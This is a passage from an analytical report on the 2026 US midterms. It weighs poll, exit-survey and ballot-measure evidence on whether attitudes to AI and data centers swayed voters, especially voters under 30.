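| 45–64 | 51% | 46% |
| 65 and over | 53% | 46% |

The Democrats' lead among voters under 30 was 35 points in the 2026 midterms, up from 14 in 2024. But it had also been 35 points in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Early exit polls cited in *The Gen Z Midterm Vote and What It Means* (Deckman, 2026) put the 2026 lead much higher, at 48 points, but this was also close to the 2018 lead on that measure, which was 49. Dislike of AI may have influenced some of these voters, but a return to the 2018 lead doesn't need a new explanation.

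Other causes have better support. Deckman, who heads the polling organisation PRRI, points to young men's falling approval of President Trump and their opposition to the war in Iran. Money also mattered. According to CIRCLE, 73% of young voters who felt they were falling behind economically chose a Democrat, compared with 51% of those who felt they were getting ahead. AI could be one reason some of them were falling behind, but the survey doesn't show that.

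CIRCLE estimates that 27% of young people voted, the same as its early estimate for 2022. They cast about 11% of all votes, so a 21-point swing among them moves the national margin by about 2.3 points. Contreras cautions that pollsters used different methods in 2024 and 2026, and that the surveys can't show whether young voters switched parties or different young people voted.

The evidence that AI influenced voters overall depends heavily on how pollsters asked about it. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects poll results on data centers, the large computing sites that run AI. In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had played a major or crucial part in their choice of a congressional candidate. But in a national survey by TrueDot.ai a few days before the election, only 3% named data centers as their most important issue.

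TrueDot also tested the effect of question wording by randomly splitting its 1,952 registered voters in two. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had any influence at all, and only 33% said they did. OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, paid for the survey, but the random split provides convincing evidence that the wording affected the responses.

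Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the data center issue did hurt Republicans, since Trump was almost alone among national politicians in praising the centers. It concedes that Democrats who advertised on the issue tended to do worse than other Democrats. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to gain. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such advertisements.

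CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed them and still largely voted Republican. None of these figures is broken down by age, so they can't show whether younger and older people voted differently over AI.

### Data-center ballot measures

Local votes on data centers were far more one-sided. Lundry counted 47 measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes overall. Reason counted 41 measures, two of which that side lost. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning of land for a data center, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

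These votes are weak evidence of attitudes to AI at work, because someone who uses a chatbot every day at the office may still oppose a data center nearby. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harm from AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) likewise lists electricity rates, water use and job creation as concerns in both parties. Opposition also grows as the site gets closer to home. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters that Lundry cites, 40% opposed data centers nationally, 52% in their state and 65% in their own town.

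Ballot counts don't record voters' ages, but the majorities were so large that young people could have decided only the closest contests. If voters under 30 cast 11% of the ballots, as they did nationally, and all of them voted for restrictions, about 70% of older voters must have done the same to produce the overall 73%. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents adopted zoning, their only way to gain a say over a planned data center, with 53% of 627 votes. A united youth vote could have decided that result, but nobody knows how the township's young people voted.
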